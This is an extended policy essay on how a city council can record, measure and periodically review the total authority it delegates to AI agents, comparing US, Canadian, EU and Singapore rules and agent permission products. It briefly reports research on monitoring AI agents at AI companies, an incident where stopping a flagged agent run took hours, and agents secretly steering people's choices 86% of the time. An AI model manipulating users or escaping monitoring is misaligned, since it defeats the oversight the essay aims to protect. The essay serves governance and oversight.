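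Suppose the senior official receives five test applications in a year, along with 60 real ones. If she had a 50% chance of catching each test, she would miss all five only 3% of the time (0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03), so missing all five is strong evidence that she catches fewer than half. Catching all five is less conclusive, because someone who catches only 55% of bad grants would still catch all five about 5% of the time.

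Each manager decides only about five low-risk renewals a year, so five tests each would double the number they review. The city could instead give each of the 14 managers one test a year and combine the results. If the managers refused all 14 test renewals, the city could be 95% confident that they catch at least 80% of similar flaws on average, since managers who caught 80% would refuse all 14 only about 4% of the time.

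Obvious tests would make reviewers look better than they are. The council's reviewer should therefore base the tests on faults the city has found in real grants, and vary them so that people don't learn to recognise the tests instead of the faults.

If the city punishes people for poor results, managers may refuse sound applications to protect themselves, or hide their mistakes. The experts interviewed by Baumer and colleagues thought people report errors more readily to a team they find approachable. After a poor result, the city should first check whether the person had enough time and information. A poor result also casts doubt on that person's recent approvals. If the senior official misses all five tests, someone else should recheck the real grants she renewed that year, starting with those that let an agent pay out money.

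## Reviewing the whole handover at once

A city could refuse every bad application and still end up with 120 sensible grants that together give away more authority than its council wants. Sorting the grants into eight groups helps, because one official sees refunds and bank details together, but nobody yet sees all eight groups. The council also has to review the cumulative handover, which is the sum of all grants in force and their joint effect on what it can still decide. This review needs a few figures that describe the total and a procedure that ends in a decision.

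### Five measures and their flaws

The most obvious measure is the share of decisions that AI makes without a human, but it depends heavily on which decisions the city counts. Suppose that in one day the mail agent routes 1,900 letters, the refund agent settles 40 claims, and clerks decide 60 other claims and appeals. AI makes 97% of the 2,000 decisions. If clerks took back the mail, that share would fall to 2%, although the agents would have just as much power over residents' money. The council should therefore see a separate figure for sensitive decisions, those that move money or affect someone's rights. In this example, AI makes 40% of the sensitive decisions whether or not clerks take back the mail.

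The city also has to decide when a human has really taken part. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if people approve an agent's proposals as a formality, the agent has more autonomy than the policy states. It recommends checking how long approvals take and how often people edit or reject proposals. Asking staff is less reliable. In a software organisation described in *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026), 32 of 33 people reported that their AI agent could take actions such as editing files or running commands. But when another questionnaire asked ten people whether an agent could act unsupervised or needed approval, four were unsure. Published evaluations won't show what an agent is allowed to do either, because most evaluations of autonomy rely on tests of what an agent can do, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026).

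A second measure is the share of AI-made decisions that staff could take back within a week. In the rehearsed withdrawal of the refund agent, the two clerks had time for 16 of 40 daily claims, so the share for refunds is 40%. The city can't just average these results, because fallback plans share staff. Thirty agents have plans that rely on the same four people. If all thirty stopped at once, those four people could cover at most 42% of the hours, even if each plan had passed its own rehearsal.

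The council should also know how many staff can still do the work. Rather than rely on a list of names, the city could give people 20 old cases to decide without the agent. Some should be cases the agent got wrong, since a clerk may know how to pay a refund but be unable to tell when the agent has refused one unfairly. Such tests are rare. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that researchers' proposed metrics for automated AI research don't address whether staff understand it.

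Dependence on a supplier is better measured by how many agents would stop working if its systems suddenly failed than by how many run on its model. If 40 of the 120 agents run on one supplier's model, the share is a third, but other agents may rely on those 40, as the refund agent relies on a separate agent for identity checks. Two suppliers may also rent the same model from a third company, so a failure there could stop the agents of both.

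The fifth measure is the number of areas where AI both acts and checks the results. For example, a second AI system might check the refund agent's payments while no clerk looks at either system's work. A department could remove an area from this count by having someone glance at one case a month, so the council should also see how many cases people check and how many planted errors they catch.

### What AI companies measure about themselves

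AI companies have begun to publish figures like these about their own research. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reported how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people and software oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. The first measurement uses a scale from AL0, where AI has no part in a task, to AL5, where AI works with full autonomy. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises.

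IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured Claude's share of its internal AI research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then researched how the company did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded it. By August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, and no category had reached full autonomy.

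Claude models did both the research and the grading, and they may share blind spots. A renewal file that an agent writes about itself has the same weakness. Small grading errors could hardly explain a rise from 1% to 26%, but drawing the line between "collaborates" and "leads" slightly differently could account for some of it. A city that uses AI to calculate its own figures should have a person grade a random sample.

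An average can also hide areas that AI runs entirely. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, warns that people may take some part in most work while AI leads every task in one line of research. A figure of 26% could mean that AI leads about a quarter of the tasks in every area, or all the tasks in a quarter of the areas. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to report each category and flag any line of research in which AI leads every task. The council should ask for the same breakdown.

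Anthropic's research is close to being an area where AI both does the work and checks it. Its monitoring software flags about 100,000 agent transcripts a week, and people review about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues estimate from the share flagged that the agents produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, so people read about one in every one to two million. That may be enough if the software picks the right 50. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had published a test of its human reviewers by November 2026.

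To test the whole chain, Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting flaws in the agents' work and counting how many get past both the software and the people. If the software flags 80 of 100 planted flaws and the reviewers recognise half of those, the company catches only 40%, even though it could truthfully report that its software catches 80%. Speed also matters. In one incident at OpenAI, software flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the run. If a sudden surge of problems produced 5,000 flags, clearing them at 50 reviews a week would take almost two years.

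*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes tracking the gap between the oversight a company's AI systems need and the oversight they get. If the city's agents need 100 hours of checking a month and staff do 60, the gap is 40 hours. The council may learn more from the trend in this gap than from the number of agents, because a city that adds agents and reviewers at the same rate hasn't lost oversight.

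Outsiders can check such figures only as far as the organisation lets them. Anthropic gave METR, an independent evaluation group, extensive access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR had secured the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted. A city has fewer commercial secrets, and each of its contracts can allow the council's reviewer to see the data behind all five measures and publish the results.

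None of these figures shows how much delegation is too much. *Comprehension Audits* makes the same criticism of the proposed metrics for AI research, which don't specify a level at which a company should stop automating. The council has to set the limit itself, and it is likely to set it badly if it looks only at what has changed since last year.

### Why the baseline has to stay fixed

Suppose agents make 10% of the city's sensitive decisions in 2027, when the council first measures the total. In 2028 the share is 20%, and councillors accept the rise because the agents have worked well. They accept another ten-point rise in each of the next five years. By 2033, after six reviews, agents make 70% of these decisions, although nobody voted to go from 10% to 70%.

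Each rise also removes a larger fraction of the decisions that people still make. The first cuts their share from 90% to 80%, which removes a ninth of those decisions, while the sixth cuts it from 40% to 30%, which removes a quarter.

The report to the council should therefore always show the first year. In 2033 it might look like this.

| Measure | 2027 | 2032 | 2033 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitive decisions that AI makes without a human | 10% | 60% | 70% |
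| AI-made decisions the city could take back within a week | 80% | 46% | 42% |
| Staff who pass a test on the work | 60 | 24 | 21 |
| Agents that would stop if the largest supplier failed | 33% | 52% | 55% |
| Kinds of work in which AI both acts and checks | 2 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 13 of 40 |

The last two columns show a fairly ordinary year, but compared with the first column, the city has lost about two-thirds of its trained staff and nearly half its ability to reverse the handover.

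*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), a mathematical study of a person who takes advice from an AI, uses a fixed baseline too. Its index of disempowerment at time t is

Dis(t) = V(alone) − E[V(t)]

V(alone) is how well the person could have done without the adviser, starting from their original situation. E[V(t)] is how well they can expect to do given how they now behave with the adviser. The study measures both against the person's original goals. If V(alone) is 100 and E[V(t)] is 85, the index is 15, however small the change since last year.

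Gradual losses of human control are easy to miss without a long record. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small decreases may go unnoticed until people have already ceded authority, and suggests looking for them with long-term studies or time-series forecasting methods. That suggestion concerns military AI and is untested, but a city can easily plot five numbers a year to look for similar decreases.

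The baseline is useful only if the city keeps counting in the same way. Otherwise a change in what it lists can look like growth, as it did in NASA's AI inventory. If the city changes a definition, it should calculate the figure under both the old and new definitions for at least one year. It should also track a fixed list of perhaps 40 kinds of decisions, as a price index tracks a fixed basket of goods, so that thousands of trivial new decisions don't obscure a change in the important ones.

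The council can keep a fixed baseline without treating 10% as the right amount. It may decide that 40% is better and record this as the approved level. But the 2027 column should stay in every later report, because replacing it with the newly approved level would let the drift start again.

### Three ways to decide on the total

One procedure is to ask councillors whether they would grant the whole set today if no agent had any authority. This removes the advantage existing arrangements have just because they exist. But nothing happens if the answer is no, and the answer may be yes only because the city no longer has staff to do the work. Councillors can check for this by answering twice, first for the city as it is and then as if it still had its trained staff of 2027. If they say yes the first time and no the second, they are keeping the handover because they can't reverse it, and the next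 budget should pay for training.

Another option is a ceiling on total authority, so that once it is reached, existing grants must be cut before a new one is added. A limit on the number of grants would be easy to evade, since a manager could merge five grants into one. A ceiling works better on something harder to disguise, such as the total amount that agents may pay out in a day. Suppose that ceiling is $20,000 and existing grants add up to $18,000. A manager who wants an agent to pay up to $5,000 a day in emergency support must first get another office to give up $3,000 of its daily limit. The permit office might agree, because its agent has a $5,000 limit but has never paid out more than $1,500 in a day.

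The ceiling makes departments compare a new grant with the old ones, which approving each grant separately never does. But its level is somewhat arbitrary, so it may block a worthwhile grant, and departments may keep useless grants to trade later. Ending unused grants reduces this hoarding. The council could also raise the ceiling, but only by a public vote that shows the 2027 figure.

A ceiling on quantity doesn't protect particular decisions. An agent might cut staff training or switch off the monitoring of other agents only once a year, which would barely affect any of the five measures. The council therefore needs a list of decisions it won't delegate. Pistillo and colleagues recommend such lists for AI companies, where the reserved decisions might include deploying a model, approving a very large training run, and weakening the oversight of agents. They report that Anthropic is considering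 requiring human approval for certain decisions but hasn't said which. The city's list might include setting fees, changing the rules of the ledger, and removing the last trained person from a task.

The third procedure is to give all 120 grants the same end date, so the council must act. But missing that deadline would be so disruptive that councillors might approve anything to avoid it.

The city can get most of the benefit of a common date by keeping the grants' staggered dates but making them all depend on a single council authorisation that expires a year after each election. New South Wales has a similar timetable for reviewing ordinary delegations. If the council misses the date, nobody may issue or widen a grant, and a person must approve every sensitive decision until the council votes. This is unpleasant enough to make councillors act, but mild enough that they can still refuse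 to renew the authorisation.

Of the three, asking whether the council would grant everything again is the best way to learn what it wants, but the answer has no effect without the common date. The ceiling is most useful between elections, when new requests keep arriving one at a time.

### Britain's review of the EU's powers

Between 2012 and 2014 the British government reviewed a much larger handover. Over four decades of membership, the UK had come to share decisions on trade, energy, the environment and much else with the institutions of the European Union. The Conservatives and Liberal Democrats, who formed a coalition in 2010, agreed to examine the balance of these powers, or "competences" (Eatock 2016, *The Balance of Competences Review in the United Kingdom, 2012-2014*).

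William Hague, then foreign secretary, wrote in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's launch paper, *Review of the Balance of Competences* (2012), that the EU had steadily gained influence without governments or the public being able to take stock "in the round". The city's council could give the same reason for reviewing its whole handover to AI at once. The UK review covered everything deriving from EU law that affected the country. Departments took evidence from businesses, campaign groups and other governments, and published it alongside 32 reports.

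The launch paper also ruled out specific recommendations and any look at alternative models for the relationship, so nobody could use the review to ask whether Britain would agree to the whole arrangement afresh. The government was to decide later "how best to draw together the analysis", but it published no overall analysis.

David Lidington, the Europe minister, defended this decision before a committee of peers in March 2015. According to the transcript, the House of Lords EU Committee's *Review of the Balance of Competences* (2015), he said that conclusions going beyond agreed coalition policy would have been either a long list of points on which ministers disagreed or the few that everyone accepted. He also said that a summary would have left out important evidence, that people could have quoted it out of context, and that the launch paper had left open whether to publish one. But the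 paper left open only how to combine the reports, which supports his critics.

The committee welcomed the reports but criticised the government for not drawing them together, which it said "diminished" the whole review (Statewatch, *UK-EU*). Its chairman, Lord Boswell, saw no point in spending up to £5 million on an excellent review and then "burying it" (UK Parliament, *Review of the Balance of Competences between the UK and EU*, 2015). In a debate, Baroness Morgan complained that the thorough reports led to no overall assessment of whether the EU was good for the UK (Parallel Parliament, *EU*, 2015). The minister replied that the reports stood by themselves and that attitudes would be different in two or three years (Parallel Parliament, 2015). An expected change in attitudes is a better reason to repeat such a review than to leave out its conclusion.

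The review was also accused of bias, even though it avoided drawing a conclusion. As early as July 2013, *The balance of competences review oddly imbalanced*, from the think tank Civitas, argued that the first reports favoured the EU.

The work did have uses. Lidington told the peers that officials had used it to prepare a British paper on digital trade, that departments gave the reports to new staff, and that the European Commission read them closely. But no department had spent anything on publicity, and Lord Kerr, a member of the committee, said the reports had "dropped like stones into a deep, deep pool". In June 2016 the British public voted to leave the European Union. Voters had to judge the whole relationship, which the government had avoided doing in its 32 reports, though a short overall assessment might not have changed anyone's vote.

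Before the review starts, the city should therefore decide who will write the conclusion and which question it must answer. If councillors disagree, they can publish a majority and a minority view of two pages each, which would have addressed most of Lidington's worry about the lowest common denominator. The city should also budget for the work. One British department spent £500,000 of staff time on four reports, and the committee's officials used that figure to estimate £4 million for all 32. Lidington said the review had cost nothing extra because the staff were already employed, but that ignores the other work they could have done.

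### Testing whether a review changes minds

Reviewing the total is meant to recover the council's reflective intent, but it may not be enough. Although the five measures can correct councillors' beliefs and a binding vote lets them act on their values, neither ensures that those values are still their own.

The city can test the claim easily. Before the review, each councillor privately writes down what share of sensitive decisions they think AI makes and what share they would accept. They answer the second question again after the review and six months later. Suppose the typical guess is 15%, the true figure is 40%, and councillors would accept 25% on all three occasions. The review has then uncovered a handover they didn't intend. If they instead raise their answer from 25% to 40% as soon as they learn the true figure, they may simply be adjusting to whatever exists. Good reasons could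 also explain the change, so councillors should write down what persuaded them.

### The objection from competition

A council may want less automation and still feel unable to choose it, because those who delegate more will win. Pistillo and colleagues describe this pressure among AI companies. Once AI does most of the steps in a process, the people who do the rest hold everything up. If the automated steps take almost no time, a process that is 80% automated runs about five times as fast as it did originally, and one that is 90% automated runs ten times as fast. Going from 50% to 60% raises the speed only from 2 to 2.5 times the original. Holding back therefore gives up more speed as the handover grows. Anthropic has reported that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for people.

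The objection is weak for the city, because no rival is competing to pay its residents' refunds and a review that takes a few weeks of staff time doesn't slow the agents down. Where there is competition, a review can still separate what the principal wants from what it thinks it has to do. A company might record that it would let AI lead only 15% of its research if its competitors did the same, but needs 26% while they don't. Anthropic says it expects its own figures would shift if companies coordinated to slow down, which suggests that they partly reflect what other companies are doing.

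A statement of this kind gives regulators and competitors something to negotiate over, but it doesn't remove the competitive pressure. If an early lead in AI becomes permanent, as some companies expect, a firm that holds back alone may lose its influence and change nothing. In that case, only rules that bind all the competitors would help, and no single principal can make those rules through its own review.

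### When preferences have changed

After six years with agents, councillors may no longer mind a handover that would have alarmed them in 2027. If so, a review will accurately record preferences that the handover has shaped. The mathematical study of AI advice measures losses against the person's original goals and leaves changes in those goals to future work.

Direct evidence is limited. Among conversations that Claude users rated between late 2024 and late 2025, Sharma and colleagues found that a growing share could distort someone's beliefs, values or actions. They don't know why, but the kind of people who submit ratings may have changed, or users may have come to trust AI more.

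As one defence, the council could write down in 2027 which decisions it wants people to keep, and why. A later council that disagrees would have to explain what it has learned. "The agent has wrongly refused fewer claims than our clerks did" is a reason that can be checked, whereas "we're used to it" suggests that councillors have merely adapted. The 2027 statement shouldn't bind later councils, since the 2027 council knew little about AI agents and may have been wrong.

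The council could also put the same evidence to a group of residents chosen by lot, leaving out anyone who works with the agents. If the residents reach the same view as the council, that view is less likely to be the result of habit inside city hall. This check will stop working once everyone has grown up with such systems. By then the written reasons may be the best remaining evidence of what people wanted before they had them.

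### When the information comes through AI

The council might learn about its agents from a summary written by another AI. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people's AI agents were secretly assigned an option to favour, and people chose that option 86% of the time. The size of the effect depends on how often they would have chosen it anyway, but the figure is high enough that a human signature does not prove a human decision. An honest summary can also mislead, for example by leading with the savings and leaving the loss of trained staff until page nine.

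A city can largely avoid this. Its ledger is short enough for each councillor to read in full. Clerks can count a sample of decisions by hand, and a person outside city hall can run the staff test. If councillors also want AI summaries, they should ask for one in favour of the handover and one against it, preferably from different suppliers' models. They should write down their own views before reading either.

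These remedies don't scale to an AI company. When OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, it ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that one person reading full-time would need at least 3,500 years to read the text those agents produced. People in such a company have to rely on AI to tell them what other AI has done. They can plant flaws and study small random samples, but a sample may miss a rare and serious problem, so this objection remains strong for the organisations that delegate the most.

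### When handing over a great deal is right

A review that could only reduce the handover would have its own bias. Suppose clerks get 4% of 10,000 yearly refunds wrong and the agent gets 1% wrong. Keeping the clerks in charge would cause 300 extra mistakes a year. Councillors who know this and have seen the whole handover may reasonably decide to hand over refunds and much else. Sharma and colleagues don't treat deference as a harm in itself. They note that adults sometimes choose to give others authority over them, and they worry mainly about people who do so without informed consent or adequate safeguards.

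The council's ability to take back authority matters most. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes a low level of human influence from permanent disempowerment, in which people have also lost every realistic means of regaining it. AI doing work that people used to do isn't enough to count as permanent disempowerment. By that standard, a city where agents make 70% of sensitive decisions and staff could take most of them back is safer than one where agents make 30% and nobody else knows how to make them. The paper also warns that formal authority can outlast real influence, so without the rehearsals and staff tests, the council's legal right to end every grant is little evidence that it could manage without the agents.

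Keeping the ability to take authority back from AI costs money. Giving clerks enough refund claims to stay in practice costs about $5,200 a year, and similar practice for all 20 sensitive grants would cost about $104,000 a year. The council might pay for 12 of them and decide that the work under the other eight, such as assigning inspection dates, could stop for a month without serious harm while the city trained people or found another supplier. The handover would be large and partly slow to reverse, but councillors would have chosen it knowing the cost of the alternative.

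## How far current rules and products go

The city doesn't have to build its whole scheme from nothing, because governments already regulate some uses of AI and software companies sell controls for agents. Five questions show how much any of these would give it:

- Does somebody record each grant?
- Does the grant expire?
- Who renews it?
- If nobody renews it, does the AI really have to stop?
- Does anyone ever review the total?

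The table applies these questions to four sets of public rules and two products. The US rules are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the director of the White House budget office (OMB), known as M-25-21. Canada's are in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in 2019. The EU's are in its AI Act, and Singapore's are in a framework for AI agents published in January 2026. The products are Claude Code and Microsoft's Entra, which controls who can use which systems at work.

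| | Recorded? | Expires? | Who renews? | Does a lapse bind? | Total reviewed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Yearly list, with many commercial products left out | No, though waivers need yearly certification | The official who granted the waiver | Agencies must stop high-impact uses that lack safeguards | No |
| Canada's directive | Published assessment of each system | No, but departments must update the assessment | The department using the system | No automatic effect | No |
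| EU AI Act (high-risk duties, from December 2027) | Logs of what the system did | Only certificates from outside assessors | The outside assessor | Only for those certificates | No |
| Singapore's framework | No duty | No duty | No duty | No duty | No duty |
| Claude Code | Saved rules in a settings file | Some approvals end with the session | The user | Yes, for those approvals | No |
| Microsoft Entra | Each agent's identity and access | Optional end dates | An approver the company chooses | Yes, for access that Entra controls | No |

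### The US duty to stop non-compliant AI

M-25-21 imposes the strongest duty to switch AI off of the public rules. It requires safeguards for "high-impact" AI, including testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring and a way to appeal. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put these in place. If a use doesn't comply, the agency "must safely discontinue use of the AI functionality".

Some agencies stopped using AI tools, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, which draws on inquiries to 28 agencies. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every use that did not meet the risk management requirements. The Department of Veterans Affairs retired four high-impact uses or moved them back to development. It kept 90 others, some of which help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams, and reported on their safeguards. But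 NASA's only high-impact use still lacked an independent review, and the one in use at the Environmental Protection Agency had not met every requirement. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had not published an update.

Other agencies avoided the duty by relabelling their tools. The Department of Energy reclassified two Microsoft Copilot tools as not high-impact, so the safeguards no longer applied. That may have been correct, since an office assistant rarely decides anything important, but the department was judging its own tools, and relabelling a tool is much easier than testing it. *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (Alder, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management said AI supporting the evaluation of job applicants probably isn't high-impact either. M-25-21 presumes that pre-employment screening is high-impact,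 but only when the AI's output is "a principal basis" for the decision.

The duty under M-25-21 to stop using an AI tool that lacks the required safeguards differs from a sunset clause. A tool that has the safeguards can run indefinitely, and the agency does not have to decide by a set date whether to keep it. Agencies must schedule reassessments but can choose how often to hold them. Pilots of "limited scale and duration" are exempt from the safeguards, and M-25-21 sets no maximum for either.

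Under M-25-21, the council of chief AI officers, which coordinates the agencies, ends in April 2030 unless the OMB director extends it. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard for a particular system, but must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, publish a summary and certify every year that the waiver is still valid. Agencies therefore have to reconsider each year whether a system may skip a safeguard, but not whether it should keep its authority. M-25-21 also has no rule that a waiver ends if it isn't certified.

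The people who make these decisions are often involved in the work they are judging. The chief AI officer who granted a waiver also certifies it, and that officer's job includes promoting AI. Vought encourages agencies to let the official responsible for a programme's results accept the risks of its AI. In the city, that would be the revenue manager. An independent reviewer inside the agency must first comment on the impact assessment, which helps, but the official can still accept the risk.

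A Department of Homeland Security (DHS) policy that took effect in September 2026 lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement in it, including outright prohibitions such as the ban on improper large-scale surveillance of individuals, according to *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026). Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that such a waiver needs no review by the privacy or civil rights offices, no notice to Congress or the public, and has "no expiration date". The policy requires waivers to be consistent with government-wide policy, so the yearly certification in M-25-21 should still apply to that memorandum's own safeguards, but probably not to the surveillance ban, which is a DHS rule.

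DHS must also share its AI models and code across the department and the wider government. Bowman welcomed the possible gain in transparency but warned that one office could use a model that another had reviewed for a different mission. In the city's terms, using the same software for a new mission would be a new grant of authority and would need its own ledger entry.

### What the US records leave out

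An impact assessment under M-25-21 contains much of what belongs in a ledger entry. It includes the AI's purpose, its expected benefit compared with the agency's existing process, estimated costs, a schedule for reassessments and the signature of the person who accepted the risk. But agencies only have to write one for high-impact uses.

For other uses, the main record is the yearly inventory, but many commercial products don't get their own entries. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) calls it "impracticable" to require an entry for every use that relies on these products. Agencies instead certify that such uses exist, though they must still list each high-impact use. If the city copied this rule, the only record of the assistant that logs in as Osei might be that general certification.

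Records of what AI did can disappear too. The US National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* says that using an AI platform doesn't by itself create a federal record. Whether a prompt or an answer counts as one depends on factors such as whether the agency relied on it in a decision. Some federal records are "transitory", and staff may destroy them once they no longer need them. Under a rule like this, the city might lose the rejected advice that it needs to calculate a tool's departure rate, though keeping everything would be expensive.

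### Canada's scheduled reassessments

Canada's directive covers automated systems that make or support federal decisions affecting people's legal rights, privileges or interests. Before putting one into use, a department must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that assigns the system one of four impact levels. The directive applies only to systems that departments developed or bought after 1 April 2020, so older ones may have no assessment.

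Under the 2023 text of the directive, departments had to review and update each assessment on a schedule. The October 2025 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* says they must "review, approve and update" it. Requiring approval is an improvement because a clerk can update a form without anyone deciding whether the system should continue. Departments must also repeat these steps when the system's functions or scope change. They choose their own schedule, though the secretariat suggests more frequent reviews for systems that affect many people or have a high impact level.

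Under Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a department that misses its review breaks the rule, but the system keeps running. The directive allows any penalty available under Canada's financial administration law. *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, a secretariat staff report by Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, says the secretariat had not yet disciplined anyone under the directive. Departments had published only five assessments by then, so there had been few chances to find a breach.

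Under the 2023 text, approval before launch becomes stricter as the impact level rises. Systems at levels I and II need no special approval and may make decisions without a person. The department's most senior official must approve a level III system, and a committee of ministers must approve a level IV system. At both levels, a person must make the final decision. After launch, the official in charge of the programme that uses the system is responsible for keeping the assessment up to date.

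The level depends on a score the department calculates itself. The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 75. If the safeguards earn at least 80% of their points, the department deducts 15% from the risk score. Suppose the city's refund agent scored 90 for risk, which is 53% of the maximum and puts it at level III. With 60 points for safeguards, its risk score would fall to 76.5, or 45%, which is level II. Rewarding safeguards is sensible, but here it would let the city drop two of the strongest, because the agent could decide refunds without a clerk or senior approval.

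Departments that don't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, since an unknown safeguard earns the fewest points. For questions about risks, it can make a system look safer than it is, and more so the less the department knows about it. Colorado's rule that agencies under sunset review bear the burden of proof is a better model for the city.

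Canada also reviews the directive itself. It originally did so every six months, but officials found this unworkable. Bitar and colleagues gave four reasons:

- Departments were adopting automated decisions slowly, so there was little new evidence every six months.
- Frequent changes made the rules less predictable.
- Amendments took too long. Those from the first review took more than 18 months, and by then the use of AI in government had changed.
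- The team was nearly always reviewing the directive, which left less time to help departments follow it.

According to the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the government agreed to review the directive every two years, with extra reviews when its chief information officer asks for them. The lesson for the city is that it gains little from reviewing something more often than it can act on the results. However, these reviews examine whether the directive works, not how much authority the systems under it hold in total.

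The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) later proposed collecting better evidence about individual systems. Departments would document complaints, unexpected effects and every time a person overrides a system. They could then calculate how often people override each system.

### Postponed duties in the EU and voluntary ones in Singapore

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them six days before that date, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. These uses include hiring and credit scoring. The duties for other high-risk systems start in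 2028. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, says the delay is meant to give the EU time to finish technical standards and guidelines and to set up national authorities.

The Act as adopted in 2024 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. Organisations that use them must keep the logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee the systems, with the ability to override or stop them. The logs record a system's actions, but they are not a ledger of the authority delegated to it. If the city kept the logs for only six months, they would cover only half the year before the council's annual vote on a sensitive grant of authority.

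Before public bodies first use a high-risk system, they must also record the period during which they intend to use it. When that period ends, they can keep using the system and only have to update the information.

The Act sets expiry dates elsewhere. When an outside body certifies a high-risk system, the certificate lasts at most four years for an Annex III system and five for AI in regulated products, and an extension requires a new assessment. Most suppliers of Annex III systems can assess their own products, though, and if they do, there is no certificate. The city also has to decide how much authority to give a product, which a certificate doesn't cover. Most of the city's 120 agents, such as those that sort mail or answer parking queries, probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

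Singapore's framework for AI agents is voluntary, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. Its four areas include "assessing and bounding the risks upfront" and making people "meaningfully accountable", according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026). Companies remain legally accountable for what their agents do, which gives them some reason to follow the advice. But a company doesn't break the framework if it never sets an end date or reviews its agents again, and legal accountability usually matters only after someone has suffered harm.

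### Permission settings and Microsoft Entra

Claude Code users can grant the agent temporary or lasting permission with a single click. According to Anthropic's 2025 documentation, approval to edit files lasted until the session ended, but telling the agent not to ask again about a type of command saved a rule for that project with no end date. Users could list and delete saved rules, so the settings file worked as a small ledger. However, it had no field for recording why a rule was made, and the program never prompted users to confirm that they still wanted old rules.

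Consumer agents can avoid building up many standing permissions by asking before each important action. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it said the agent would request permission before actions with real consequences, such as purchases. But people who see many requests may stop reading them. An app that can read someone's email, by contrast, usually keeps that access until the person disconnects it. Android removes permissions from unused apps, which is a better default for connected accounts like these.

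Entra comes closer to what the city needs. In the version that Microsoft previewed in late 2025, each agent has its own identity and a human sponsor. If the sponsor leaves the company, the sponsor's manager takes over. The company can bundle an agent's access rights into a package with an end date. As that date approaches, Entra notifies the sponsor, who can request an extension or let the access end. The company can require someone other than the sponsor to approve the extension.

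These features cover four of the five questions fairly well, if the company uses them. End dates are optional, and access that an administrator grants outside a package may never expire. Entra controls which systems an agent can reach, but not every decision it makes there. It could let the refund agent into the payments system, but the payments system itself would have to enforce the $500 limit.

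Entra can't check the combined effect of several agents either. Companies can mark two access packages as incompatible so that no single user holds both, but this wouldn't prevent the forged-letter fraud, in which two agents each need only one package.

### Anthropic's position on irrevocable power

Anthropic is unusual among AI developers in having a written position on giving AI power that people couldn't take back. In its January 2026 constitution, which describes the character and behaviour it wants its Claude models to have, the company says it expects to widen what AI may do on its own as trust grows. It considers giving AI irrevocable, high-stakes power a much larger step that calls for "extreme caution" and that it wants to avoid for now where possible. It also warns that society might take this step unwisely or by accident.

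The warning about accidents is the most relevant part for the city. An agent's power over refunds could become nearly irrevocable if the clerks lost the skill to take over, even with a grant that expires every three months and even though nobody there would vote to make that power permanent.

In the constitution, Anthropic also asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight, including attempts to stop or correct it. If training achieves this, Claude is more likely to stop using authority that has lapsed. But the constitution is a guide for a model and a statement of the company's views. It doesn't give Anthropic's customers a record of the authority they have granted, an end date for it or a test of whether they could still manage without Claude. A city that agrees with Anthropic about irrevocable power would have to run its own rehearsals and staff tests to check whether it had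 granted any.

### The question that every arrangement fails

None of the six arrangements requires anyone to review the total authority ceded to AI. The next rarest of the five measures is an end date on the AI's authority, which only the two products offer, and only as an option. Recording is the most common, although the records are often incomplete.

M-25-21 comes close to requiring a review of an agency's AI uses as a whole. Agencies must list their uses every year, and large agencies must have a board to govern their use of AI. The board could easily review the whole list, but M-25-21 doesn't require it to. Agencies must also assess their overall "AI maturity", which mainly means their ability to adopt more AI. A government may reasonably want that, but it would also help to know which uses agencies could no longer do without, and maturity goals don't measure this.

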